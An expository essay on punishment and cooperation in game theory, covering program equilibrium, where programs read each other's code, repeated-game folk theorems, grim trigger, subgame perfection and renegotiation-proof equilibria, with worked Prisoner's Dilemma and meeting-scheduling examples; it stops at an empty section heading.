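# Cooperation through readable programs and through threats: what players must believe about punishment

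## What a program game is and what counts as punishment

Game theory studies situations in which each player's result depends on everyone's choices. One of its oldest problems is how self-interested players can keep to an outcome they all like when each could do better by departing from it. The standard answer is punishment, because a player who expects to suffer for departing will not depart. Players who meet repeatedly can punish a departure in a later round, but players who meet only once need another way to punish. One option is a program game, in which each player hands the decision to a computer program, and the programs read each other's code before they act. The players can then write the punishment into the code.

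In much of the work on program games, players cooperate because their programs respond harshly to any deviation. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) instead assume players are certain that rivals will not punish certain changes of program, and they use this assumption to derive a minimum payoff for everyone. Whether the assumption is reasonable depends a good deal on what "punish" means.

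### Two example games

The *base game* is the game that the programs play for their owners, with its actions and payoffs. The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gives an everyday version in which two programmers each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. Both gain if both open their disks, but each does best when only the other's disk is open. In the table, player 1 picks the row and player 2 picks the column. Player 1's payoff comes first in this table and in every later pair.

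| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices, one per player, where no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Here a player who defects gets 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. So each player defects whatever they expect the other to do, and mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium.

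Both players prefer mutual cooperation (2, 2) to mutual defection (1, 1). Moving from (1, 1) to (2, 2) is a *Pareto improvement*, a change that leaves no player worse off and at least one better off. An outcome is *efficient* if no Pareto improvement on it is possible. Efficiency is a weak test that even (3, 0) passes, because any other outcome would leave the lone defector worse off.

A payoff pair is *feasible* if the players can produce it by some way of playing the base game, including by lottery. If they toss a coin to decide who defects alone, each gets 1.5 on average, so (1.5, 1.5) is feasible, whereas (3, 3) is not. Tennenholtz lets each player randomise independently, while Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, also allow lotteries that the two players run jointly.

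A player's *minmax payoff* is the lowest payoff the other players can hold that player to, given that the player makes the best reply to whatever they do. If player 2 cooperates with probability q, player 1's best reply is to defect, which earns 3q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 2q. This is smallest at q = 0, so player 1's minmax payoff is 1. The cooperator in the (3, 0) outcome gets only 0 and could get 1 by defecting.

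DiGiovanni and colleagues use a different base game, which they call the Scheduling Game. Two people delegate the choice of a meeting time to AI assistants, and the meeting happens only if the assistants pick the same slot.

| What the assistants pick | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both pick slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both pick slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both pick slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| They pick different slots | 0 | 0 |

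Matching on any slot is a Nash equilibrium, since a player who moves away alone drops to 0. Slots 1 and 2 are efficient. Slot 3 is inefficient, though it looks like the fair compromise, because both players switching to slot 1 would give player 1 two more units and leave player 2's payoff unchanged.

The Scheduling Game is a *bargaining problem*, meaning that the players rank its efficient equilibria differently. The Prisoner's Dilemma, as a base game, is not one, because it has a single equilibrium, which both players dislike. A player who is told exactly what the other will do still defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in the Scheduling Game that player matches the other's slot, which solves the problem.

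In the Scheduling Game, player 1's minmax payoff is 3/7, or about 0.43. Player 2 can hold player 1 to this average by choosing slot 1 with probability 1/7 and slots 2 and 3 with probability 3/7 each, which makes every slot equally good for player 1. No other mixture pushes player 1 lower, and if player 2 had to choose a single slot, player 1 could match it and get at least 1. By symmetry, player 2's minmax payoff is also 3/7. A mismatch, which gives each player 0, is therefore worse than anything a hostile opponent could impose on a player who responded well.

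### Submitting a program instead of an action

In a *program game* each player chooses a program. The program takes the other player's program as its input and produces an action in the base game as its output. If the players submit programs p₁ and p₂, player 1's action is p₁(p₂), player 2's action is p₂(p₁), and player 1's payoff is

u₁(p₁(p₂), p₂(p₁)).

The players submit their programs at the same time, so neither has seen the other's program when choosing their own. The programs can then read each other.

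Tennenholtz's program for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates if the other player's program has exactly the same text and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, they both cooperate and get 2 each. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1, so the pair of copies is a Nash equilibrium of the program game. Tennenholtz calls such an equilibrium a *program equilibrium*. Two programs that always defect also form an equilibrium. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, prove more generally that any Nash equilibrium of the base game in which nobody randomises carries over to the program game, because players can always submit programs that ignore their input.

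Rules that respond to each other can easily fail to produce a result. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices makes both advertisements true. They avoid this problem by having each rule respond to the other side's rule, not to the action it produces, and program games do the same. The programs must also finish running. Tennenholtz uses a language without loops so that every program halts. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) offers the alternative of assigning a default action, such as defection, to a program that never halts.

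A program is one kind of *conditional commitment*, a binding rule that makes a player's action depend on the other players' commitments. Kalai and colleagues also count price-matching promises and legal contracts, and DiGiovanni and colleagues add climate bills whose terms depend on other countries' bills. The model assumes that each program can read the other in full, but real cases fall short of this. Duclaux and colleagues point out that outsiders may be able to query a deployed AI model without seeing its internal workings.

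### How a departure meets its answer

Suppose two players have been cooperating in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and one of them defects. The defector gets a payoff of 3 for that round. The other player finds out afterwards and can't punish the defection until the next round, so the threat of punishment deters only a player who cares enough about later rounds.

A program game has no such delay before punishment. A player deviates through a *change of program*, which means submitting a different program from the one expected. The other program reads the new code before either side acts and responds in the same, single play. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a divorce in which the spouses face a Prisoner's Dilemma and may hire lawyers. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else, while a tough lawyer is always aggressive. If a spouse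 swaps a flexible lawyer for a tough one, the other side's flexible lawyer knows whom they are facing and turns aggressive at once. The spouse who switched therefore never gets the payoff of 3, and this holds even if both spouses are impatient.

In a repeated game with visible actions, players respond to what others did, but a program responds to the other program's text and can respond differently to two texts that would lead to the same action. If the owner of one copy of Tennenholtz's program adds a blank line to it, the other copy will defect, even though the owner's intentions haven't changed. A program might also punish a clause that only offers the other side something. So the owner of a program has to worry about rivals who punish harmless changes as well as harmful ones.

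### Three meanings of punishment

In its harshest sense, punishment means holding a player to their minmax payoff. In Tennenholtz's general construction, all the other players switch to actions that do this when one player's program differs from the agreed text. With this threat, any feasible payoff profile that gives each player at least their minmax payoff can be an equilibrium outcome. Game theorists call this type of result a *folk theorem*. It also means that the Prisoner's Dilemma has a bargaining problem. If player 2 always cooperates and player 1 defects half the time, the average payoffs are (2.5, 1). Programs can sustain these payoffs as well as (2, 2), and the players disagree about which is better.

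DiGiovanni and colleagues use "punishment" for something milder and more general: responding to a changed program less favourably than to the original, however good or bad the original response was. Punishment in this sense can occur without minmax punishment, and vice versa. A program that always defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma holds its opponent to the minmax payoff of 1, but it doesn't punish any change of program, because its response never varies. Conversely, suppose player 2's program in the Scheduling Game picks slot 1 against the expected program and slot 3 against any other. If player 1 submits a different program that still matches player 2's slot, player 1 gets 1 instead of 3. This is a severe punishment, but it leaves player 1 well above the minmax payoff of 3/7. From here on, "punishment" without qualification means this comparative kind.

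Refusing a deal is different from punishing the player who offers it. Suppose the two players' programs would by default pick different slots and earn nothing, and player 1's program offers to move both sides to slot 3. If player 2's program declines and plays its default, each player misses a gain of 1. Player 1 still gets 0, the same as if the program had made no offer, so the refusal has not punished player 1 for adding the offer.

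Refusing a deal to a changed program counts as punishment when the expected program would have got the deal. If player 1's expected program asks for slot 3 and gets it, and a greedier version that also asks for slot 1 gets nothing, player 1 loses a unit by switching to the greedier version.

DiGiovanni and colleagues' basic assumption is, roughly, that when two programs fail to agree on an improvement, each treats the other as it would have treated a version without the offer. Rivals can still refuse an improvement and might well want to, and the paper discusses the worry that they will do so to avoid losing bargaining power. This is a separate objection from the claim that rivals may punish the offer, which is the only one of the two that contradicts the assumption.

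### What players believe about answers they never see

In a Nash equilibrium of a program game, neither player could do better by submitting a different program, given the one the other player submitted. Checking this requires working out how the rival's program would have responded to every alternative, as Kalai and colleagues stress in defining their own version. When two copies of Tennenholtz's program meet, both cooperate and neither carries out its threat. The equilibrium therefore depends on responses that nobody observes, and the definition assumes that players' beliefs about those responses are correct.

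*Subjective equilibrium* drops that requirement. Each player has a probability distribution over the programs the other might submit, and chooses the program with the highest expected payoff under those beliefs. The beliefs may be wrong, so two players in the Scheduling Game who are each confident that the other will give way can both insist on their favourite slot and get (0, 0). No Nash equilibrium can have this outcome, because 0 is below the minmax payoff.

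DiGiovanni and colleagues take the term from Kalai and Lehrer (1995), in *Subjective games and equilibria*, but their definition is looser than the one Kalai and Lehrer (1991) gave for repeated games in *Subjective Equilibrium in Repeated Games*. The earlier definition required each player's beliefs to predict the play that actually results, so that experience could only reinforce them. Dropping this requirement makes sense for a single meeting, because the players have no earlier rounds to learn from. But a great many programs can then be justified by some belief or other, so the interesting results have to come from restrictions on what players may believe, such as a no-punishment assumption.

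Beliefs that fit everything a player observes can still be wrong about punishment. Suppose both players of the Prisoner's Dilemma submit programs that always cooperate, and each believes the other's program cooperates only with cooperators. Both expect 2 and get 2, but either could have got 3 by defecting, because neither program punishes defection. Levine and Fudenberg (1993) named the general concept in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*. Each player does the best they can given their beliefs, which are correct about what happens in equilibrium but may be false about what would happen otherwise. In a program game, the players could discover the mistake by reading each other's code after the game, when it is too late to change their programs.

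*Superstition and Rational Learning* (2005) studies how long such a mistake can last when people do get to experiment. Its example is the Code of Hammurabi, under which an accused person leapt into a river. If the accused drowned, the accuser took their house; if the accused survived, the accuser died. The law deters false accusations only if people believe that the river spares the innocent. In the paper's model, patient young people try a few crimes and learn what happens to criminals, so a rule that relied on lightning to strike the guilty would soon collapse. The belief about the river can last because crime is rare and would-be false accusers seldom get a chance to test it.

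Players in a one-shot program game have even less chance to learn from experience than Hammurabi's accusers, because they get no practice rounds. Unless they bring experience from other games, they must base their beliefs about how a rival will treat a changed program on reasoning about what that rival would want to write.

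## Cooperation sustained by threats of later punishment

Economists developed the standard theory of punishment for *repeated games*, in which players play the same base game every round and see what everyone did in earlier rounds. A *strategy* specifies an action for every possible history of play, including histories the player never expects to see. On the classic view, fear of later retaliation is enough to support cooperation among patient players, however tempting a single defection may be.

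A *discount factor* δ, between 0 and 1, measures patience. A unit of payoff in the next round is worth δ units now, either because the player is impatient or because the game might end before then. A stream of payoffs u₀, u₁, u₂, … has the average value

(1 − δ)(u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …).

Multiplying by 1 − δ puts the total on the scale of a single round, so a player who gets 2 in every round has an average of 2.

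### Grim trigger in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Two players who follow *grim trigger* start by cooperating and keep cooperating as long as neither has defected. After any defection, both defect in every later round. Ray (2006), in *Repeated Games*, analyzes this strategy for the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs given earlier.

Against grim trigger, a player who keeps cooperating gets 2 in every round, a total of 2/(1 − δ). A player who defects gets 3 now and 1 in every later round, a total of 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Defecting doesn't pay if

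2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, and so

δ ≥ (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 1/2.

The numerator is the defector's gain in the round they defect, and the denominator is the drop in their payoff afterwards. At δ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 20 in total and defecting is worth 12. At δ = 0.4, cooperating is worth about 3.33 and defecting about 3.67, so the threat doesn't deter defection.

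The punishment already holds players to their minmax payoff of 1, so no harsher threat would let less patient players cooperate in every round. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, find the same threshold in their version of the game. The players defect in every round of every equilibrium when the discount factor is below 1/2, and many other equilibria exist when it is exactly 1/2.

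Grim trigger also requires the defector to keep defecting during the punishment. If each player reacted only to the other's defections, a player who had defected once would go back to cooperating while the other player defected. No player would want to follow that part of the plan, because cooperating in that round would give 0 and defecting would give 1.

The threat also works only if, after every round, there might be another. If both players know which round is the last, neither can be punished later for defecting in it, so both will defect. Since they will defect in the last round whatever happens, the threat can't deter defection in the round before it either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

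### The folk theorem

Folk theorems extend the idea behind grim trigger from one outcome of one game to nearly every outcome of nearly every game. No equilibrium can produce infeasible payoffs or leave a player below the minmax payoff, limits that Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994) call obvious in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games*. Surprisingly, these are almost the only limits when players are patient.

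In the version for Nash equilibrium, take any feasible payoff profile that gives each player more than their minmax payoff. If players discount the future little enough, the repeated game has a Nash equilibrium with exactly those average payoffs. Fudenberg and Maskin give a short proof. Everyone plays the actions that produce the target payoffs until one player deviates, and from then on the others hold that player to the minmax payoff forever. (If several players deviate at once, everyone ignores it.) Suppose player j gets vⱼ in every round on target, could get at most bⱼ in a single round by deviating, and has minmax payoff mⱼ. Then deviating doesn't pay if

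vⱼ ≥ (1 − δ)bⱼ + δmⱼ, or δ ≥ (bⱼ − vⱼ)/(bⱼ − mⱼ).

Because vⱼ is larger than mⱼ, the fraction is below 1 and some discount factor satisfies the condition. With bⱼ = 3, vⱼ = 2 and mⱼ = 1, the condition is the same as the one for grim trigger.

The theorem covers very unequal bargains. Suppose that a lottery before each round of the Prisoner's Dilemma tells the players what to do. With probability 0.4, player 1 defects while player 2 cooperates, and otherwise both cooperate. The average payoffs are (2.4, 1.2). Player 2 can gain 1 in any round by defecting when the plan calls for cooperation, but then loses an average of 0.2 in every later round, so player 2 complies only if δ is at least 5/6. Player 1 would lose an average of 1.4 in every later round, and so complies if δ is at least about 0.42. Player 2 will accept being exploited if patient enough, but has to be much more patient than player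 1.

Threats can even keep players in an outcome worse than the one they would reach without threats. Ray gives a game with actions A, B and C whose only one-round equilibrium has both players choosing A, for 4 each. In the repeated game, they can keep choosing B, for 2 each. A player who switches to A gets 3 in that round, but both players then choose C for two rounds and get nothing before returning to B. A player who refuses to choose C gets 1 in that round and restarts the two rounds of C. If δ is at least about 0.71, neither player ever gains by breaking the pattern. Ray complains that the folk theorem explains too much, because it was meant to account for cooperation but accounts equally well for mutual harm.

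### Making punishment worth carrying out

A Nash equilibrium can depend on threats that nobody would want to carry out. Suppose player 2 in the Scheduling Game threatens to hold player 1 to the minmax payoff of 3/7 forever. This requires player 2 to pick slots at random and often miss the meeting. Player 2 would average between 1/7 and 9/7 a round, depending on which slot player 1 picks. Player 2 would do better to stop punishing and match player 1's slot, so the threat won't deter player 1 if player 1 foresees this.

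Game theorists therefore ask for a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, in which the players' plans remain best replies to one another after every possible history, including those in which someone has deviated. Grim trigger meets this condition in the Prisoner's Dilemma, since a player who expects the other to defect forever can do no better than defect. Fudenberg and Maskin credit James Friedman with the general result that patient players can sustain any payoffs that are better for everyone than those of some one-round equilibrium. The players do so by threatening to switch to that equilibrium for good if anyone deviates. They need no extra incentive to carry out the punishment, but it can be no harsher than a one-round equilibrium.

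Players need a reason to carry out harsher threats. Robert Aumann, Lloyd Shapley and Ariel Rubinstein had supplied one for players who don't discount future payoffs. The other players hold a deviator to the minmax payoff just long enough to wipe out the gain from deviating, and they then punish anyone who fails to take part. This scheme can break down when players discount. In one of Fudenberg and Maskin's examples, the punisher gets −2 a round while the target gets 0. Only the threat of a longer punishment could make the punisher accept that, and those who had to impose that longer punishment would need the threat of one longer still. But discounting players give distant rounds so little weight that lengthening the punishment eventually adds almost no deterrence.

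For two players, Fudenberg and Maskin solve this with a limited punishment. After any deviation, both players minmax each other for a fixed number of rounds and then return to cooperation. If either deviates during the punishment, they restart the count. A player who deviates while being minmaxed can get at most the minmax payoff in that round, and doing so delays the return to cooperation. The punishment must be long enough to make the original deviation unprofitable, but short enough that completing it and then cooperating is still better than receiving the minmax payoff. If the players are patient enough, such a length always exists, so the folk theorem holds for subgame-perfect equilibrium in every two-player game.

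With three or more players, the others may be unable to punish one player without punishing themselves just as much. Fudenberg and Maskin give a game in which three players each choose one of two options, and everyone gets 1 if all three choose the same option and 0 otherwise. Any two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing different options. But however the three randomise, at least one of them can secure 1/4 by choosing well. So if α is the lowest average payoff in any subgame-perfect equilibrium, some player can get 1/4 now and at least α afterwards, which means

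α ≥ (1 − δ)/4 + δα, and hence α ≥ 1/4.

The minmax payoff is 0, but patience never brings payoffs between 0 and 1/4 within reach.

In this game, all three players always get the same payoff, so nobody can reward the punishers without also rewarding the offender. Fudenberg and Maskin rule this out with a *full dimensionality* condition, which requires the set of feasible payoff profiles above the minmax payoffs to have as many dimensions as there are players. For three players, the set must be a solid region, not a line or a flat surface. The players can then minmax an offender for a limited time and afterwards move permanently to an outcome that gives each punisher a small bonus. A punisher who shirks becomes the new target and forfeits the bonus. However small the bonus is, it outweighs the temporary loss from punishing if the player is patient enough, because the bonus is permanent.

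Players who are only moderately patient need to know how harsh a credible punishment can be. Ray works through an example from Dilip Abreu in which two firms choose low, medium or high output.

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | 10, 10 | 3, 15 | 0, 7 |
| **Medium** | 15, 3 | 7, 7 | −4, 5 |
| **High** | 7, 0 | 5, −4 | −15, −15 |

The firms want to keep output low and earn 10 each. If both respond to a deviation by producing medium output forever, which is the one-round equilibrium, the threat works when δ is at least 5/8. If both instead produce high output for one round and then start afresh, the threat works when δ is at least 3/5. The firms need still less patience if the offender has to produce low output forever while the other firm produces high output. The offender then gets 0 in each round and the punisher gets 7. The punisher could get 15 for one round by cutting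 back to medium output, but would then get 0 in every later round, which deters the punisher if δ is at least 8/15.

Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, proved that if any threat can sustain a given path of play, so can the threat of switching to the subgame-perfect equilibrium that is worst for whoever deviates. The punishment depends on who deviated, not on what they did, and the other players restart it if the offender resists. Mailath, Nocke and White (2004), in *When the Punishment Must Fit the Crime*, showed that when players move in sequence within a round, they may need to fit the punishment to the particular deviation.

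### What players must believe after a deviation

A player tempted to deviate must expect to lose more from the others' response than they gain by deviating. Each punisher must expect to be worse off if they are lenient. When the punishment is temporary, everyone must also expect cooperation to resume afterwards, because otherwise an offender has no reason to accept the punishment.

The expected punishment need not be severe. If a deviation gains g now and lowers the player's average payoff by d from the next round on, the player has no net gain from deviating as long as δd ≥ (1 − δ)g. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where g = 1, a player with δ = 0.9 will cooperate to avoid a loss of only 1/9 a round. But players must expect some loss. If they believe that nothing they do now will affect later play, each chooses the action with the highest payoff in the current round. When everyone does this and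 predicts the others correctly, they play a one-round equilibrium in every round.

If players believe that past play won't affect later play, they can sustain only one-round equilibria. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means permanent defection. Players lose much less in the Scheduling Game, since they can still take turns between slots 1 and 2, which are both one-round equilibria. Punishment is therefore needed only to sustain outcomes from which some player would want to deviate in the current round. In *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, Farrell and Maskin (1989) discuss the view behind such beliefs, that the past is sunk and so shouldn't affect what anyone does next. They call it extreme because it rules out every threat.

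Doubt about the other player's strategy also matters. Suppose a player thinks the other is equally likely to follow grim trigger or to defect always. Following grim trigger earns an average of 2 against grim trigger and δ against constant defection, while always defecting earns 3 − 2δ and 1 respectively. Grim trigger is therefore the better choice only if δ is at least 2/3, rather than the usual 1/2. The threshold now depends on the payoff of 0 for cooperating with a defector, which does not affect the usual condition. Blonski and Spagnolo argue on similar grounds in *Prisoners' Other Dilemma* that cooperation is often implausible even where it is an equilibrium.

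Doubt can help cooperation too. Fudenberg and Maskin consider a game with a known last round in which each player assigns a small probability ε to the other being "crazy", meaning here that they are committed to grim trigger whatever their interests. Suppose n rounds remain in the Prisoner's Dilemma and neither player discounts. Defecting now earns at most 3 + (n − 1). Cooperating until the other defects earns 2n if the other is committed and at least n − 1 if not. So cooperating is better if

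2nε + (n − 1)(1 − ε) ≥ n + 2, or n ≥ 3/ε − 1.

If ε is 1%, this holds whenever at least 299 rounds remain. In a game of 10,000 rounds, two perfectly self-interested players can therefore cooperate until about the last 300 rounds, because each thinks the other might be committed. But Fudenberg and Maskin also show that other kinds of craziness, just as unlikely, can support nearly any outcome in the folk theorem's range, so which outcome the threats support depends on the kind of craziness the players suspect in each other.

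### Agreeing to forget a deviation

Subgame perfection ensures that no player wants to abandon a punishment alone, but the players might still agree to abandon it together. Under grim trigger, after one defection both players get 1 a round when they could get 2 by cooperating. If they can talk, the victim might propose to overlook the defection and go back to cooperating. Farrell and Maskin argue that it is inconsistent to expect the players to keep punishing, since players who believe that cooperation is sustainable will not give it up just because one of them once cheated. But if players expect to be forgiven, the threat of punishment no longer deters them from cheating.

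Ray (2006), in notes also called *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, shows how renegotiation can undermine cooperation in a game with only two rounds. In each round the players can get (4, 4), (3, 3) or (1, 1) by choosing the same action. The last two are one-round equilibria, but at (4, 4) either player can get 5 by switching. The players can still begin with (4, 4) if they plan to follow it with (3, 3) after compliance and (1, 1) after a deviation, because a deviator gains 1 now and loses 2 later. In the second round, however, both prefer (3, 3) to (1, 1) whatever has happened. If they're free to renegotiate, they will choose (3, 3) even after a deviation, so they can't sustain (4, 4) in the first round. Each player then gets 3 in both rounds instead of 4 and then 3, so the freedom to make a Pareto improvement later leaves both worse off.

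Farrell and Maskin turn the objection into a test. A subgame-perfect equilibrium specifies how play continues after each possible history. It is *weakly renegotiation-proof* if none of these continuations is strictly better for both players than another. Grim trigger fails because its cooperative continuation gives (2, 2) and its punishment gives (1, 1). The test is weak because it compares an equilibrium's continuations only with each other, so constant defection passes by having only one. In a *strongly renegotiation-proof* equilibrium, no continuation may be strictly worse for both players than any weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium. Some games have no strongly renegotiation-proof equilibrium.

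### Punishments that benefit the punisher

The objection applies only to punishments that hurt both sides. Van Damme (1986), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that players in the Prisoner's Dilemma don't need such punishments. After a defection, the offender can do penance by cooperating for a round while the other player defects. The offender gets 0 and the punisher gets 3, and both then return to cooperation. If the offender defects instead, the penance starts again in the next round.

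With a single round of penance, an offender who accepts it averages 0(1 − δ) + 2δ = 2δ, counting from the start of the penance. A player who defects from mutual cooperation gets 3 once and then this punishment, so defecting doesn't pay if

2 ≥ 3(1 − δ) + δ(2δ).

An offender who refuses the penance gets 1 in that round and then faces it anyway. Accepting is at least as good if

2δ ≥ (1 − δ) + δ(2δ).

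Both conditions simplify to (2δ − 1)(1 − δ) ≥ 0, which holds when δ is at least 1/2, the same threshold as for grim trigger. The punisher's average payoff is 3 − δ, which is more than the 2 from forgiving immediately, so the punisher prefers to carry out the punishment. At δ = 0.9, the offender averages 1.8 and the punisher 2.1 from the start of the penance, instead of 2 each. The punishment is also efficient, so no other agreement would make both players better off.

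An early draft by one of the two had claimed that cooperation in this game would not survive renegotiation. Farrell and Maskin (1989) accepted van Damme's correction in a published reply, *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*, including that the required patience is exactly the same. They also gave a general condition for two patient players to sustain the payoffs (v₁, v₂). To punish player 1, the players need a pair of actions that gives player 2 at least v₂ and player 1 less than v₁, even if player 1 makes the best reply. They need a corresponding pair to punish player 2. *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"* (Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon, 2019) found an error in the proof that these conditions are sufficient and repaired the proof by making the conditions slightly stricter.

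In other games the requirement makes collusion harder to sustain. The harshest punishment in Abreu's output game gives the punisher 7, so both firms would rather return to 10 each. They can instead make the offender produce low output while the other firm produces medium output, which gives the offender 3 and the other firm 15. If they do this for one round and then return to low output, the threat deters only firms with δ of at least 5/7, up from 8/15. Farrell and Maskin calculate that when two firms compete on price, each must get almost a third of the joint profit for full collusion to survive renegotiation, however patient the firms are.

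Renegotiation can also destroy cooperation completely. In Farrell and Maskin's version of stone-paper-scissors, the winner gets 1, the loser gets 0, and both get 0 if they choose the same thing. Players who randomise equally get 1/3 each, and by avoiding ties they could average 1/2. But a player being punished could cheat by choosing whatever beats the punisher's most likely choice, and would win at least as often as the punisher does. So no punishment can keep the offender's payoff low while the punisher does well, and only the one-round equilibrium payoffs survive renegotiation. Such games are exceptional. Evans and Maskin (1989) proved in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games* that in almost all two-player games, patient players have an efficient, weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium.

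### Punishing the offer to renegotiate

Farrell and Maskin assume that two players who would both gain from dropping a punishment will agree to drop it. Safronov and Strulovici (2017), in *From self-enforcing agreements to self-sustaining norms*, instead make the negotiation part of the game. After a round, one player may get the chance to propose a new plan, which they carry out if the other accepts. If the other rejects it, what happens next can depend on who proposed it.

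Suppose Ann and Bob are carrying out a punishment that hurts both, and Bob proposes to end it. If both expect a rejection to lead to Ann's favourite equilibrium, which is Bob's least favourite, Ann will reject the proposal and Bob will regret making it. If they also expect the reverse when Ann proposes, neither will suggest an improvement that both want. When proposers are punished this way, patient players in the Prisoner's Dilemma can again sustain every payoff profile in the folk theorem's range, including very inefficient ones. The threat works only if the players' interests conflict. If a single outcome is best for both, nothing can reward a player for rejecting it, so the proposal succeeds.

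Safronov and Strulovici contrast their approach with *no-fault disagreement*, an axiom of David Miller and Joel Watson. Under this axiom, what happens after bargaining breaks down can't depend on who or what caused the breakdown, so Ann could not expect a reward for turning Bob down. DiGiovanni and colleagues restrict one-shot program games in a similar way by assuming that a failed offer goes unpunished.

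## Programs that punish any change in the other's code

Players who meet only once can't punish each other in a later round, but each can commit to a rule that reads the other's rule. Kalai and colleagues conclude that such players can escape the Prisoner's Dilemma without repetition, because a rich enough set of conditional commitments gives them the payoffs that patient players get by meeting repeatedly. The simplest such rule punishes any difference between the other player's code and its own.

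### Where the program came from

The idea of conditional commitment is older than these programs. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces it to Thomas Schelling, who argued in 1956 that a bargainer can gain by committing to a conditional choice. But two players who act simultaneously can't both react to what the other does. Nigel Howard tackled this problem in 1971 with "metagames", in which players choose from several levels of rules. At the lowest level a player picks an action, and at each higher level a player picks a response to every rule at the level below. Kalai and colleagues suspect that few people applied metagames because they are complex.

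A program's text exists before the program runs, so another program can respond to it without waiting for an action. In 1984 Preston McAfee described a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates if the other program's text equals its own and otherwise defects. J. V. Howard arrived at the same idea from philosophy. His *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988) took up an argument that two completely rational and fully informed players should cooperate even in a single play, and replaced the players with programs to make the argument clearer. According to *Program equilibrium—a program reasoning approach* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2013), Howard wrote a BASIC program that prints "Same Program" when given its own text and "Different Program" when given anything else.

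Such a program needs access to its own text. It can't contain a full quotation of itself, because the quotation would have to contain another quotation, and so on. Programmers solve this problem with a *quine*, a program that stores a template with a gap in it and rebuilds its whole text by inserting the template into the gap. *loebian cooperation version 2*, a LessWrong forum post, uses this technique to prove that cooperation is an equilibrium between ordinary programs. Tennenholtz's language has a built-in name for the program's own text, so his programs don't need a quine.

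In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) also count Ariel Rubinstein's book *Modeling Bounded Rationality* (1998) among the early work on programs that read each other. Tennenholtz then named the equilibrium and extended the idea from the Prisoner's Dilemma to every finite game.

### Checking every change of program

Suppose player 2 submits the code-comparison program in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Player 1 gets 2 by submitting an exact copy. Against any other program, player 2's program defects, so player 1 gets 0 by cooperating, 1 by defecting, and 1 − x by cooperating with probability x. The only other possibility is a faulty program that never settles on an action, and Tennenholtz assumes that its owner gets less than the worst payoff in the base game.

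The exact copy is therefore player 1's only best reply, and every alternative yields at least one unit less. This result doesn't depend on a discount factor or on the size of the temptation. If a lone defector got 3,000 instead of 3, grim trigger would sustain cooperation only between players with a discount factor above about 0.9997. The code-comparison program would still sustain it, because it defects against any program that differs from its own, so a player who switched programs would never get the 3,000.

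This shows only that the program is the best reply to itself. In Kalai and colleagues' divorce example, where each spouse can hire a flexible lawyer, hire a tough one or do without, the flexible lawyer is never worse than the alternatives, whatever the other spouse does. The code-comparison program has no such guarantee when players can submit any program. A rival might submit a program that cooperates only with programs that always defect. Against that rival, always defecting would earn 3 and the code-comparison program would earn 1. To have reason to choose the code-comparison program, a player has to expect the rival to submit a copy of it, or at least not to submit something like this.

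### Tennenholtz's theorem and its proof

Tennenholtz's theorem covers games with any number of players. A payoff profile is achieved by some program equilibrium if and only if it gives each player at least their minmax payoff and the players can produce it by each choosing an action or randomising independently.

To prove the first half, Tennenholtz writes a single program for all the players to submit. It contains a list of what each player should do to produce the target payoffs. For each player k, it also contains a list of what each of the others should do to hold k to the minmax payoff. The computer tells each copy which player it is acting for, so the texts can be identical even when the players' actions differ. Each copy then does the following:

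1. Compare every other player's text with its own, in order. On finding that player k's text is different, play the assigned part in holding k to the minmax payoff, and stop.
2. If all the texts match, play the assigned part of the target.

When everyone submits this program, all the comparisons succeed and the players get the target payoffs. If only player k submits something else, every other player's program detects the difference and plays its part in punishing k. Whatever k's program does, k gets at most the minmax payoff, which is no more than the target, so k has no reason to change.

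For the other half, a player must be able to secure the minmax payoff against any rival program. With two players, a program can do this by ignoring its input and playing the mixture of actions with the highest guaranteed average payoff. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, that guarantee equals the minmax payoff. In the Scheduling Game, player 1 picks slot 1 with probability 1/7 and slots 2 and 3 with probability 3/7 each, which earns 3/7 against any slot. The rival's program can read these probabilities but can't predict which slot player 1 will pick.

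The theorem allows some strange equilibria. Suppose the target in the Scheduling Game is for player 1 to pick slot 3 and for player 2 to toss a coin between slots 1 and 3. They miss half their meetings and average 0.5 each. Player 2 could keep every meeting by always picking slot 3, but the program that does so has a different text, so player 1's program would respond with the minmax mixture and leave player 2 with about 0.43. The threat of punishment therefore deters player 2 from a change that would benefit both players if player 1's program allowed it.

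### What independent randomisation can't reach

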